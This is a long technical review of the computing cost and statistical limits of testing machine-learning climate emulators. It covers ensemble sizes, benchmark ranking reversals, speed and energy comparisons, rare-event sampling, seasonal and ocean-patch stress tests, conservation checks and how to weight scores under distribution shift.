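The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and the IBS Center for Climate Physics in South Korea produced the CESM2 Large Ensemble with a conventional climate model. NCAR's *CESM2 Large Ensemble Community Project (LENS2)* describes 100 runs from 1850 to 2100, with grid cells about one degree wide. All follow the same scenario after the historical period. According to the IBS Center's *Large future changes in climate variability*, the runs took about 80 million hours of supercomputer time, presumably counted per processor core, and about 5 petabytes of storage. That is roughly 3,200 hours and 200 gigabytes for each of the 25,100 simulated years. Adding 100 runs of a second scenario from 2015 to 2100 would take about 27 million more hours.

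*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a smaller ensemble at commercial cloud rates. Five 250-year runs of a German climate model with 100 km grid cells would take about 7.6 million processor hours and cost about $325,000, or $260 per simulated year. At the same hourly rate, the CESM2 ensemble would cost about $3.4 million.

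Halving the width of a model's grid cells increases the computation about eightfold, because it quadruples the number of cells and requires shorter time steps. A high-end example comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which coordinates experiments among the world's climate modelling centres. CMIP (2026) reports that a simulation with kilometre-scale cells, part of the European programme Destination Earth, needs about 1.2 million core-hours per simulated year. At €0.02 per core-hour, that is roughly €25,000.

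Besides computing time, large simulation projects need storage and energy, and their runs have to queue for supercomputers. Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024), in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, collected figures from CMIP6, the project's sixth round, which produced about 40 petabytes of data. They estimate that the simulations run by a consortium of European centres emitted the equivalent of 1,692 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At some centres, queueing added as much as 78% to the time an experiment took.

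### How many runs pin down an average

Suppose we want a region's average temperature in a warmer climate, and that runs under the same forcing differ from one another with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 K. The average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n. About 95% of the time, it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the average over infinitely many runs. For a margin of m, we therefore need

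n = (1.96 σ / m)²

With σ = 0.5 K and m = 0.1 K, this gives 9.8², or about 96 runs. The table shows the margin for smaller ensembles.

| Number of runs | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.98 K |
| 3 | ±0.57 K |
| 10 | ±0.31 K |
| 50 | ±0.14 K |
| 96 | ±0.10 K |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The formula assumes that we know σ. If we had only three runs and estimated σ from them, we would have to replace 1.96 with 4.3, and the margin would be about ±1.2 K.

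The number of runs needed depends strongly on the quantity. If σ were 0.15 K, as it might be for a larger region or a longer period, nine runs would be enough for a margin of 0.1 K. Averaging over many years reduces σ, but less than it would if the years were independent, because some natural fluctuations last for decades. Lütjens and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a 30-year average of a single run did not always remove internal variability. Rainfall usually needs more runs than temperature because its internal variability is larger relative to the forced response.

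A change in climate is a difference between two averages, and both contain noise. In the example, we would need about 192 runs each of the old and new climates to estimate the change to within 0.1 K.

The same reasoning applies when we compare an emulator with its reference simulation. With n reference runs and k emulator runs, and the same σ for both, the margin on the difference between their averages is

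1.96 σ √(1/n + 1/k)

Ten emulated runs and ten reference runs give a margin of ±0.44 K. Emulated runs take little compute, so we could make 1,000 of them, but with only ten reference runs the margin would still be ±0.31 K. Reducing it much further requires more reference runs.

Noise in the reference also makes emulators look more alike. Let F be the true forced response and p an emulator's prediction of it. If we score p against the average ȳ of n reference runs, the expected squared error is

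E[(p − ȳ)²] = (p − F)² + σ²/n

When scored against the average of n runs, even a perfect emulator would have a root-mean-square error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. Suppose σ is 0.5 K, and emulators A and B have true errors of 0.1 K and 0.2 K. Against the average of three runs, their measured errors would be about 0.31 K and 0.35 K, so B's error would look about 15% larger than A's instead of twice as large. Against the average of 50 runs, the errors would be 0.12 K and 0.21 K.

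### A benchmark ranking that changes with the number of runs

Internal variability can also change which emulator scores best. ClimateBench is a benchmark for emulators that predict yearly climate maps directly from emissions. For each scenario, its reference data are the average of three runs of one climate model. Emulators train on the historical period and several future pathways, and are then scored on their predictions for 2080 to 2100 under a middle pathway not used in training.

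Lütjens and colleagues compared linear pattern scaling, a decades-old method, with the neural networks that had published scores on ClimateBench. Linear pattern scaling fits one straight line from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions to global average temperature, then one line per grid cell from global temperature to the local value. It has about 28,000 parameters, compared with 108 million for ClimaX, the network that others had cited as the best on this benchmark.

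The linear method had the smallest errors in the maps of three of the four variables: temperature, rainfall and heavy rainfall. Its normalised error on rainfall was 1.87, compared with 2.19 for ClimaX. This gap of 0.32 is small next to the spread among the three reference runs, which was 1.35 in the same units. ClimaX did better on the difference between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on particles in the air that the linear method ignores.

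Its success on temperature was unsurprising because local warming increases almost linearly with global warming. Rainfall does not have this near-linear relationship, so Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the networks had fitted noise in the three-run averages. ClimateBench has too few runs to test this, so they used another climate model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which has an archive of 50 runs of the historical period and of each of four future pathways, or 25,450 simulated years in all.

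They trained both the linear method and a small neural network, a CNN-LSTM, on averages of n simulation runs, with n ranging from 1 to 50. For each n, they drew 20 random subsets of runs, and for each subset they trained the network 20 times from different random starts. In total, they trained the network 8,400 times. They scored every result against the average of all 50 simulation runs of the held-out pathway.

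When the training data averaged three runs, the linear method predicted rainfall better than the network. The two methods tied at about six runs, and the network did better with more. At 50 runs, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day and the linear method's was 0.0785, a difference of about 5%. The linear method predicted temperature better for every number of runs, and at 50 runs its error was 0.099 K, compared with 0.135 K for the network.

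The ranking on rainfall also depended on which runs the researchers happened to draw. The network beat the linear method in at least one subset of three runs, so a benchmark with a different set of three could have had a different winner.

Lütjens and colleagues explain the crossover by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains however many runs a method is trained on. A straight line has a large bias if the true relationship is curved. Variance measures how much the fitted result changes from one training set to another. A flexible network has a low bias but a high variance, because it can fit the slow natural fluctuations in a few runs. More runs smooth out those fluctuations, so the network's variance falls. In a simplified model with one input and one output, the network overtook the straight line at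 about three runs.

The methods never differed by more than 0.015 mm a day on rainfall, which few users would notice. Lütjens and colleagues also stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving. This gave the network some information about the test, so its small advantage on rainfall is less secure than the linear method's advantage on temperature.

The test pathway also lay between pathways in the training data. Linear pattern scaling breaks down in some other scenarios, such as those where temperature overshoots a target and then falls, so it may not keep its lead under a larger shift.

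The number of runs a fair test needs depends on what the test must detect. Three runs can be enough to show that an emulator predicts that land will cool when it should warm, but they are too few to rank two rainfall emulators whose errors differ by 5%. Archives can supply large ensembles for only a few models. By December 2022, only three of the climate models that Lütjens and colleagues considered had at least 30 runs of each of the four main CMIP6 pathways.

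### Where an emulator's speed comes from

ACE2, the atmosphere emulator that predicted cooler land in some tests with warmer oceans, simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor. Beucler and colleagues put this at about 130 times the speed of SHiELD, its reference simulation, at a similar resolution. From running time and the hardware's rated power, Watt-Meyer and colleagues estimate that a simulated year takes 11.2 watt-hours with ACE2 and 8,250 with SHiELD, about 700 times as much.

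*SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) joins ACE2 to an ocean emulator called Samudra. The combined model emulates CM4, including its ocean and sea ice, and simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor. CM4 simulates 16 years a day on 6,399 processor cores and uses about 3,750 times as much energy. The emulator could produce as many simulated years as the CESM2 ensemble in 17 days, but it could not replace that ensemble because its training data came from a climate with constant pre-industrial greenhouse gases.

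Part of the speed comes from longer time steps. Samudra advances five days per step, while the ocean model it emulates advances 15 minutes, so Samudra takes 480 times fewer steps. A conventional simulation becomes unstable if its steps are too long for its grid, but a learned model does not have this limit. The emulators also compute fewer values. SHiELD has 79 vertical levels and ACE2 has eight. CM4's ocean has quarter-degree cells and 75 levels, while SamudrACE's has one-degree cells and 19 levels, or about 60 times fewer cells in total.

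Beucler and colleagues estimated how much of the speed such choices explain. They took published speeds for physics-based, hybrid and AI models, all running on graphics processors or similar chips, then multiplied each speed by the model's number of variables and vertical levels and divided by the number of chips. When they plotted the result against cell width alone, the AI models were well above the physics-based ones. Also accounting for the length of the time step removed most of this gap, and the models' average distance from the fitted line fell from 0.81 to 0.24 on a logarithmic scale.

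They conclude that much of the gain comes from computing less. The comparison is rough because it mixes carefully optimised simulation codes with research software and leaves out the computing needed to train the emulators and produce their training data. The conclusion still matters to users. Someone who needs only monthly temperature and rainfall loses little when an emulator skips the other levels and variables, but someone who needs the full state of the ocean at fine resolution would lose much of that gain.

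Running a physics-based model at coarser resolution also reduces computation. SHiELD with four-degree cells uses 300 watt-hours per simulated year, about 27 times less than the one-degree version. The emulator ACE2 uses about 27 times less again, and it reproduces the one-degree model's average historical climate with much smaller errors than the four-degree model does.

### Long runs and rare events

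Emulators can simulate long periods with little computing, and researchers have used this partly to study slow or irregular behaviour. Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran ACE2 for 1,000 years under a repeating yearly cycle to check that its climate did not drift. In five 200-year runs, SamudrACE produced El Niño events of realistic strength, although it favours a three-year rhythm more strongly than CM4 does. In these cases, an emulator can generate many more years than its training data contain. But Duncan and colleagues found that SamudrACE needed a long training record to reproduce El Niño well, even though shorter records were enough for errors in the average climate to level off.

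Rare extremes need even longer simulations. If an event has probability p in any year, N simulated years contain about Np examples, and the estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). A thousand simulated years contain about ten once-a-century heatwaves, so the relative standard error is about 32%. For a heatwave that occurs once in 10,000 years, the same precision requires 100,000 simulated years.

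Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested two ways an emulator could help. They trained the emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and studied week-long summer heatwaves over France and the US Midwest. PlaSim is fast enough that they could also run it 50,000 times to get a reliable answer.

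The simpler method was to run the emulator 50,000 times and count the heatwaves. The emulator's temperatures had the wrong average and variability, and its estimates of how often heatwaves recur were wrong even for events that happen about once a decade. The emulator was trained and tested on the same unchanging climate, so a change of climate cannot explain these errors. A larger ensemble would have reduced the sampling error without correcting the bias.

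The other way uses the emulator to steer PlaSim. The researchers start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. At set times, the emulator forecasts how hot each run is likely to become by 1 August. An algorithm then duplicates the promising runs and stops the unpromising ones. Copies of a run count for less in the final tally to correct for favoring hot runs.

With 400 runs, the method gave accurate recurrence times for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heatwave, the method was generally more than a hundred times as efficient. The gain was smaller for the uncertainty of the probability estimates over France, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events.

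In this method, the emulator only has to rank the runs, while the physics-based model computes the heatwaves. A poor ranking mainly wastes runs, but it can also produce misleading estimates. When Lancelin and colleagues ranked runs by how hot they already were, the estimated intensity levelled off for events rarer than about once a century, as if heatwaves had an upper limit.

Lancelin and colleagues propose applying the method to more detailed climate models and future scenarios, and using it to supply rare events for training and testing emulators. This could greatly reduce the computing needed to test emulators on extremes under distribution shift. They confirmed the method's accuracy with 50,000 runs in an unchanging climate, but that check would take too much computing with a detailed model.

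### A break-even calculation

How much compute an emulator saves depends on how many simulated years its users want. Suppose a simulated year takes 1 unit of compute with the physics-based model and 0.01 with the emulator. Training, including producing the training data, takes 500 units, and ordinary testing takes 100. Testing under distribution shift requires ten 50-year reference runs in each of four scenarios, which adds 2,000 units. The table gives the compute needed for an ensemble of 10,000 years, which would take 10,000 units with the physics-based model alone.

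| Cost in reference years | Without shifted tests | With shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 500 | 500 |
| Ordinary testing | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted testing | 0 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 emulated years | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 2,700 |

The emulator is still much cheaper with shifted tests, but the saving drops from a factor of 14 to a factor of 3.7. The break-even formula that Zhang, Marwah and colleagues used for learned flow solvers applies here too, with the cost of testing added to B. The emulator breaks even after

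N = B / (1 − 0.01)

or about 606 years without shifted tests and 2,626 with them.

The figure of 500 for training is in line with ACE2. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained it four times, for about 4.5 days each time on eight graphics processors. At the 700 watts per processor implied by their speed and energy figures, the training used about 2.4 megawatt-hours, as much as simulating 290 years with SHiELD. For the version that copies SHiELD, they also ran two simulations of about 82 years each, which brings the total to about 450 reference years, not counting earlier experiments during development.

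Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example with shifted tests | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 2,626 years |
| An emulated year costs 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 2,603 years |
| Five groups share the cost of the shifted test runs | 1,010 years |
| Each shifted test run lasts 90 days instead of 50 years | 616 years |
| 96 shifted test runs per scenario instead of 10 | 20,000 years |

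Making the emulator ten times faster barely changes the result, because almost all of the computing happens before its first useful run. The number of reference runs matters far more. Ten runs per scenario give a margin of ±0.31 K in the regional example above. Reaching ±0.1 K would take 96 runs, or 19,200 simulated years for the shifted tests alone, which is more computing than running the 10,000-year physics-based ensemble directly.

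Short tests need little computing. Clark and colleagues exposed ACE2-SOM's mistaken response to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide with 36 reference runs of 90 days each, about nine simulated years in total. Testing slow changes, such as heat moving into the deep ocean, requires runs that simulate decades.

The example also assumes that the emulator passes. If it fails, its developers have spent 2,600 units and still need the physics-based ensemble. With a probability q of passing, the expected cost is

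2,600 + 100q + 10,000(1 − q)

This is below 10,000 only if q is more than about 26%. Without the shifted tests, the threshold is about 6%, but users would not find out that the emulator had failed in the new climate.

Simulating 2,000 years with CM4 would take about 19 million core-hours. Simulating as many years at kilometre scale would cost about €50 million at CMIP's price. Developers could use a coarser model for most of the shifted tests, but those tests would measure how well the emulator reproduces the coarser model, not the kilometre-scale one.

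### Reusing simulations that already exist

If an archive already holds suitable shifted runs, the emulator's developers don't need to compute them, and the break-even point falls back to about 606 years. Lütjens and colleagues could download all 25,450 simulated years for their experiment because their emulators predict yearly averages, which modelling centres routinely store. Their own computing took two weeks on 400 processor cores.

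Emulators that step through the weather need more detailed data. ACE2 trains on the state of the atmosphere every six hours and on the heat and water that cross its boundaries in between. Duncan and colleagues could not use the existing output of CM4's pre-industrial simulation, so CM4 had to be rerun for 200 simulated years to save data at high frequency. They used 155 years for training, five for validation and 40 for testing. NCAR lists only ten of the CESM2 ensemble's 100 runs as having the extensive output that can drive regional climate models.

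Testing an emulator can require less archived data than training one. To compare a decade's average rainfall, researchers need monthly averages from the reference runs, along with the forcing and a starting state for the emulator. A large archive may therefore be useful for shifted tests even if it can't be used to train an emulator. This works only for scenarios that were not in the emulator's training or pretraining data.

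Archives also contain only the experiments that modelling centres chose to run. ACE's developers, for example, had to run new simulations with randomly varying carbon dioxide to correct its response. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues argue that a proper test on simulated futures needs a large and expensive set of scenarios, and that even these may not match the shift an emulator is eventually used under.

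## Can data from today's climate stand in for simulations of the future?

Simulating future climates to test an emulator can take more computing than the emulator saves. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose testing on shifts that today's climate already contains, such as the change between seasons. Winter and summer generally differ more than the climates of 1980 and 2020 do, and the archives hold decades of both. The proposal assumes that designs that cope with a change of season also cope with a change of climate. If they do, researchers could test for the future without simulating it.

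### The shift so far

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested whether the climate has shifted by comparing ERA5 for 1979 to 1988 with four later periods up to 2025, using the random splits described earlier. They used monthly global averages of near-surface temperature, the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, water vapour in the air column, and precipitation. They counted p-values below 0.01 as evidence of a shift, and the p-values fell from one period to the next on all three measures of distance.

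The test confirms that the climate has changed since the 1980s, which few climate scientists doubt, but it does not show that an emulator's inputs now fall outside its training data. Averaging over the globe removes nearly all the weather, so a warming of less than 1 K stands out clearly. A network that predicts rain at one place receives local temperatures, which can vary by tens of degrees over a year, and 1 K of warming moves few of them outside their old range.

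### Emergent constraints

The idea of learning about the future from the seasons comes from climate science. Weather forecasters can check a model against thousands of outcomes, but a projection for 2100 has only one outcome, and nobody can observe it yet. An emergent constraint is a way around this. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, describe it as a relationship

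Y = f(X) + ε

across many climate models, where X is something we can measure today, Y is a future change that we want to know, and ε is a small scatter. Researchers find the relationship by plotting one point per model. They then measure X in the real world and read off the most likely Y.

Hall and Qu (2005) gave one of the first examples in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*. Snow reflects sunlight, and when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat, which causes further warming. In each of 17 climate models, Hall and Qu calculated how much the reflectivity of northern land falls per degree of warming between April and May, and how much it falls per degree of warming between the 20th and 22nd centuries. The long-term value varied threefold between models, and the spring value varied by a similar amount. The correlation between the two was 0.92, and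 the slope of the line was nearly one. Compared with satellite data, the spring response was very close in only three models, too weak in eleven and too strong in three.

Snow adjusts to warmth quickly, so the spring melt and the retreat of snow over a century are nearly the same process. A physical explanation like this matters because a search through many variables will always find some correlations by chance. Among 100 unrelated variables, about 250 of the 4,950 pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.48 across 17 models, though chance would hardly ever produce one of 0.92.

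Williamson and colleagues show that the snow relationship has held up in three generations of climate models. Constraints on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, have held up less well. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) applied 11 published constraints, mostly derived from older models, to a newer generation. Nearly all the relationships weakened, and their ranges for climate sensitivity widened by 51% on average. Even a relationship derived from theory, between year-to-year temperature variability and climate sensitivity, failed in the newer models. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) investigate why in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*.

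Climate sensitivity depends on many processes, especially those involving clouds, which newer models represent differently from older ones. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint is best seen as specific to the process behind it. The seasons can therefore be a good guide to how snow will respond to warming without being a good guide to the warming itself.

### Do seasonal and long-term errors go together?

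Stanley-Clamp and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. Hall and Qu compared how strongly complete climate models, each of which simulates the whole year, respond to warming. The seasonal test instead compares the errors of networks trained on only part of the year. The physical argument about snow does not automatically apply to this test, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues looked for the link in data.

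They designed 200 small networks with randomly chosen sizes and training settings. Each network predicts the logarithm of a month's precipitation at one grid point from the other three variables at that point. They trained each design in two experiments. In the seasonal experiment, a network trained on one season from all years between 1979 and 2025 and predicted the opposite season. In the long-term experiment, it trained on all months from 1979 to 1988 and predicted 2019 to 2025. They ran both experiments separately for the northern and southern tropics and the northern and southern mid-latitudes, and discarded designs whose training error was in the worst tenth in either experiment.

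According to the main text, the networks were trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, but a table in the appendix lists the reverse for three of the four regions. The researchers ran both directions, so the inconsistency mainly affects how to interpret individual results.

Designs with smaller errors across seasons also tended to have smaller errors across the four decades. The correlation was statistically significant in three of the four regions. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues explain the exception by noting that where four decades of warming barely affect the errors, the differences between designs are mostly noise, so there is little ranking to predict. On a poster about the same work, they say the method requires a strong climate signal.

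The explanation is plausible, and a much warmer future would provide a stronger signal. But checking the condition requires errors from the changed climate, which nobody has for 2080. Statistical significance is also easy to reach with this many networks. With 160 to 180 designs remaining in each region, a correlation of about 0.15 is significant at the usual 5% level but would explain only 2% of the variance.

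A correlation could also arise without any link between the two kinds of robustness. Suppose the errors of design *i* are

seasonal error = aᵢ + sᵢ

long-term error = aᵢ + cᵢ

where aᵢ is how badly the design fits rainfall data in general, sᵢ is the extra error from a change of season, and cᵢ is the extra error from a change of climate. Even if sᵢ and cᵢ are unrelated, the two errors correlate, because both contain aᵢ. Discarding the worst-fitting designs reduces this effect without removing it. A more convincing experiment would check whether the seasonal error predicts the long-term error better than an ordinary held-out score does. It would also take the seasonal data only from 1979 to 1988. As it stands, the networks in the seasonal experiment learned from recent years too, so the result does not show that someone in 1988 could have used the seasons to choose a good design for the 2020s.

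### Seven larger designs

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then applied the seasonal test to ClimSim, whose networks are components for hybrid models. The networks compute how clouds and other small-scale processes affect the column of air above one grid point. The seven designs include the top five entries from a public competition. The researchers tested each of the 336 trained networks on the three seasons it had not learned from, for a total of 1,008 shifted tests.

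A network's error relative to one trained on the test season generally grew with the energy distance between the training and test seasons. This trend appeared for all seven designs, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.54, and in all four regions. It also appeared for radiation, for heat and moisture, and for rain and wind. It was strongest for networks trained on December to February (0.48) and weakest for those trained on September to November (0.21), where the rank correlation was not significant. Networks trained on autumn or spring data are probably less affected because those data lie between the extremes of the year.

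These correlations leave most of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of it, and one of 0.34 for about 12%. The tests also cover only 24 distinct distances, six pairs of seasons in each of four regions, because energy distance is the same from winter to summer as from summer to winter. The correlations use 906 of a possible 1,008 points, and all the missing points come from three designs in the southern mid-latitudes. The overall trend is still not in doubt, since it recurs in so many subsets, but it can't be used to predict how large the errors would be in a given future climate.

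Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that seven emulator designs lose accuracy when trained on data from only a quarter of the year.

### What the seasons leave out

The most important change that seasonal tests leave out is the rise in carbon dioxide. Its concentration varies by a few per cent at most over a year, while a high-emission future could double it. ClimSim's inputs include ozone, methane and nitrous oxide but not carbon dioxide, so a network could pass every seasonal test on that dataset without being able to respond to the gas. Seasonal tests cannot reveal errors like the false warming that ACE2-SOM produced when carbon dioxide quadrupled.

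Sunlight causes the opposite problem, because it changes with the seasons but not with the climate. Stronger sun and warmer air arrive together in summer, but a warm January in 2080 would combine January's sun with the temperatures of a later month. A network trained only on winter and tested on summer must handle far more sunlight than its training data contained, which no future January will require. A network that uses the sun's height as a proxy for temperature could do well in every season of today's climate and still underestimate winter warming. The seasons also shift the jet streams and tropical rain belts in ways that greenhouse warming may not.

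In the rainfall experiment, the relationship between inputs and output may also change. Three monthly averages do not determine how much rain falls, which also depends on rising air and the sequence of storms within the month. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat the seasons as covariate shift, but with so few inputs, part of the seasonal shift is probably a change in the apparent relationship between inputs and rainfall. The missing variables may change differently in a warmer climate than they do between seasons.

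Developers train an emulator on every season if it is meant for practical use. Its training data then includes summer heat, so it may handle moderate warming, such as an unusually hot spring, much better than copies trained only on winter would suggest. The seasonal test therefore compares designs rather than evaluating the finished model. Training on all seasons still doesn't guarantee a correct response to warming. ACE2.1 was trained on complete years of ERA5, yet it predicted cooler land when researchers warmed all the oceans.

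The test is also hard to apply to a global emulator such as ACE, because the two hemispheres have opposite seasons and a rollout that starts in winter reaches spring within weeks. The test suits the components of hybrid models better, because they work on one column of air at a time.

Despite these objections, networks trained on a narrow range of conditions usually do worse outside it, and researchers can show this with data they already have. For one simple rainfall task, a design's error across seasons also gives some indication of its error across four decades in most regions. Developers therefore have reason to investigate a design that does badly across seasons, but the evidence does not show that one that does well across seasons will be reliable in 2080.

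### Warming one patch of ocean at a time

Other tests need little computing because they reuse the trained emulator and change its inputs. In an ocean-patch experiment, researchers warm one region of the sea surface, run the emulator for some years, and record how the energy leaving the planet changes. Repeating this for many regions produces a map called a Green's function. The effect depends strongly on the region. Warming the western tropical Pacific heats the upper air over distant oceans, which encourages low clouds that reflect sunlight, so the planet loses more energy. Warming the eastern subtropical Pacific breaks up the low clouds there, so the planet absorbs more sunlight.

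Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, ran the experiment on three versions of ACE. They warmed each of 109 patches by 2 K at its centre in one run and cooled it by 2 K in another. At 12 years per run, this comes to 2,616 simulated years, which take less than two days on one graphics processor at ACE's usual speed. ACE2-ERA5, the version trained on ERA5, produced a map much like the average of five physics-based models, though with weaker local effects. A version trained on a weather forecasting model gave a noisy map with the wrong sign in some regions, and longer runs did not help.

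The maps can also be checked against history. If the responses add up, multiplying each patch's temperature change in a given year by its response per degree, then summing over all patches, gives the change in the planet's energy balance that year. As the oceans warmed, the planet should have sent more energy to space. The sum for ACE2-ERA5 showed no such trend, even though its map looked right.

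Van Loon and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the emulator, because ERA5 itself does not reproduce the historical trend in the energy balance and no one can observe the true map. The noisy version gave historical totals comparable to those of the physics-based models, perhaps because its errors cancelled. A faulty emulator can therefore produce a plausible map or a plausible total.

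A reference simulation removes much of this ambiguity. In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) trained ACE2 on 51 years of output from EAMv3, the US Department of Energy's atmosphere model, and ran the patch experiment with both. ACE2 took 2.3 days on one graphics processor, while EAMv3 took 331 days and 8.15 million core-hours, which would cost about $350,000 at the cloud prices that Lütjens and colleagues used.

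For three example patches, ACE2 reproduced the regional pattern of the response well. The global total was harder to reproduce, because large regional gains and losses nearly cancel and leave less than 0.5 watts per square metre. On the full map, the correlation between ACE2 and EAMv3 was 0.53. ACE2 predicted that warmer water north of the equator in the eastern Pacific would make the planet absorb more energy, but EAMv3 did not. This error would have been easy to miss without the reference runs, because the map looked broadly realistic.

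Even with a reference, internal variability limits how small a disagreement the comparison can detect. Warming a tropical patch by 2 K at its centre raises the average temperature of the ice-free ocean by only 0.016 K. The global energy balance varies by about 0.2 watts per square metre from year to year, so the difference between a ten-year warm run and a ten-year cool run has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/10), or about 0.09 watts per square metre. Dividing by the 0.032 K temperature difference between the two runs gives an uncertainty of about 3 watts per square metre per kelvin for each model, and about 4 for the difference between the models. Wu and colleagues could detect only disagreements larger than about 8. Halving that threshold would take 40-year runs of both models, which for EAMv3 would total almost 8,000 simulated years.

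Both reconstructions followed the downward trend in the energy balance since 1970, although ACE2's varied too little from year to year. Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend this version of ACE2 as a substitute for the physics-based model. They suspect that 51 years of history contain too few ocean temperature patterns. Training on the patch runs might correct this, but it could require as many years of reference simulation as the emulator was meant to save.

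### Conservation checks

Physical laws provide a test that needs no reference at all. Averaged over the globe, the water in the atmosphere can change only through evaporation and precipitation:

change in water = evaporation − precipitation

If an emulator's air gains 1 mm of water in a day while evaporation exceeds rainfall by only 0.2 mm, the other 0.8 mm has no physical source. Researchers can check energy and the mass of dry air in the same way. These checks take almost no computing, provided the emulator outputs all the flows involved.

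Van Loon and colleagues suspect that a missing energy constraint contributed to ACE2-ERA5's failure, and they hypothesise that emulators need a closed energy budget to predict accurately. But closing the budgets is not enough. *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) presents an emulator of an NCAR atmosphere model that conserves dry air, moisture and energy and runs stably indefinitely. When given ocean temperatures beyond its training range, the emulator was too cold at high latitudes, especially in the northern winter. Chapman and colleagues think the likely reason is that it has no land or sea ice that can respond to the warmth.

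An emulator's budget can balance even when the individual flows are wrong, and an emulator with a built-in budget correction passes a balance check automatically. ACE2-SOM's water budget balanced while its rainfall was wrong by almost 1 mm a day.

### What each test costs and misses

The table compares these tests with two idealised perturbations from the climate emulator experiments: uniform ocean warming and an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The emulator times assume ACE's speed of about 1,500 simulated years a day.

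| Test | Extra computing | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one season, test on the others | No new simulations, but new training runs for every season and region | Wrong response to carbon dioxide, drift in long rollouts, faults in the finished model |
| Warm one ocean patch at a time, emulator only | About 2,600 emulated years, under two days | Wrong response to carbon dioxide, errors that look plausible or cancel |
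| The same with a reference simulation | 8.15 million core-hours for EAMv3 | Wrong response to carbon dioxide, small errors hidden by internal variability |
| Warm all oceans equally | About 230 emulated years for five runs, about four hours | Wrong response to the pattern of warming or to carbon dioxide |
| Quadruple carbon dioxide abruptly | About nine reference years for 36 runs of 90 days | Errors that develop over decades |
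| Check conservation laws | Almost none | Wrong predictions that still balance the budget |

Of these tests, only the quadrupling experiment changes carbon dioxide. It works best for an emulator that copies a simulation, because researchers can quadruple the gas in the simulation too and compare the results. For an emulator trained on ERA5, they can check only whether its response agrees with theory and physics-based models.

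## How much should results under shift count in an evaluation?

Suppose a developer tests two emulators on ordinary held-out data and on shifted data, and each emulator does better on a different test. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much the shifted test should count. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different uses in mind.

### Who wants robustness to count

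Stanley-Clamp and colleagues call robustness a "first-class requirement" for evaluating and developing climate emulators, because emulators are meant to simulate a future unlike their training data. They add that much of the published work on climate emulators includes no test under shift. This is a strong case for running such tests, but it does not settle how much accuracy in familiar conditions a developer should give up to do better on them, which the paper lists as an open question.

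Beucler and colleagues make stress tests a minimum condition only for climate modelling, where good performance on the historical record is necessary but not sufficient. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between weather models and Earth system models. Even where a stress test is a minimum condition, doing slightly better on it does not necessarily make one model better than another overall.

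Henn and colleagues judge a model by its intended use, so they caution against reading too much into their warmer-ocean runs. They expected models trained only on ERA5 to make large errors or even become unstable in those runs, unless the design prevented it. Some groups build such models for seasonal forecasting and others for projections over many decades. Even so, Henn and colleagues call the wide spread of responses problematic for modelling climate change, and they describe guidance on unseen scenarios as a primary goal of climate models.

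These positions conflict less once the model's intended use is specified. A model that predicts cooler land when the oceans warm would be unfit for projections of 2080, but this flaw matters much less for a forecast of next season. It may still matter somewhat, because the three AIMIP models that cooled the land also tracked recent warming least well.

### Ways to combine the scores

The most common rule is a weighted average. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used one. Entrants had to calculate the flow of power through an electricity grid faster than a conventional solver. The training data and the ordinary test included cases with one power line disconnected, while cases in the shifted test had two lines disconnected in the same region. Each test counted for 30%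 of the total and speed for 40%. The table shows the top three official entries and one that the organisers removed. Its last column, which was not part of the competition, gives each entry's lowest score.

| Entry | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Speed | Weighted total (%) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPowerFlow | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 62.9 | 0.17 |
| LEAP-PINN | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 58.0 | 0.29 |
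| Toronto transformer | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 41.8 | 0.33 |
| Speed-only entry (removed) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 47.7 | 0.13 |

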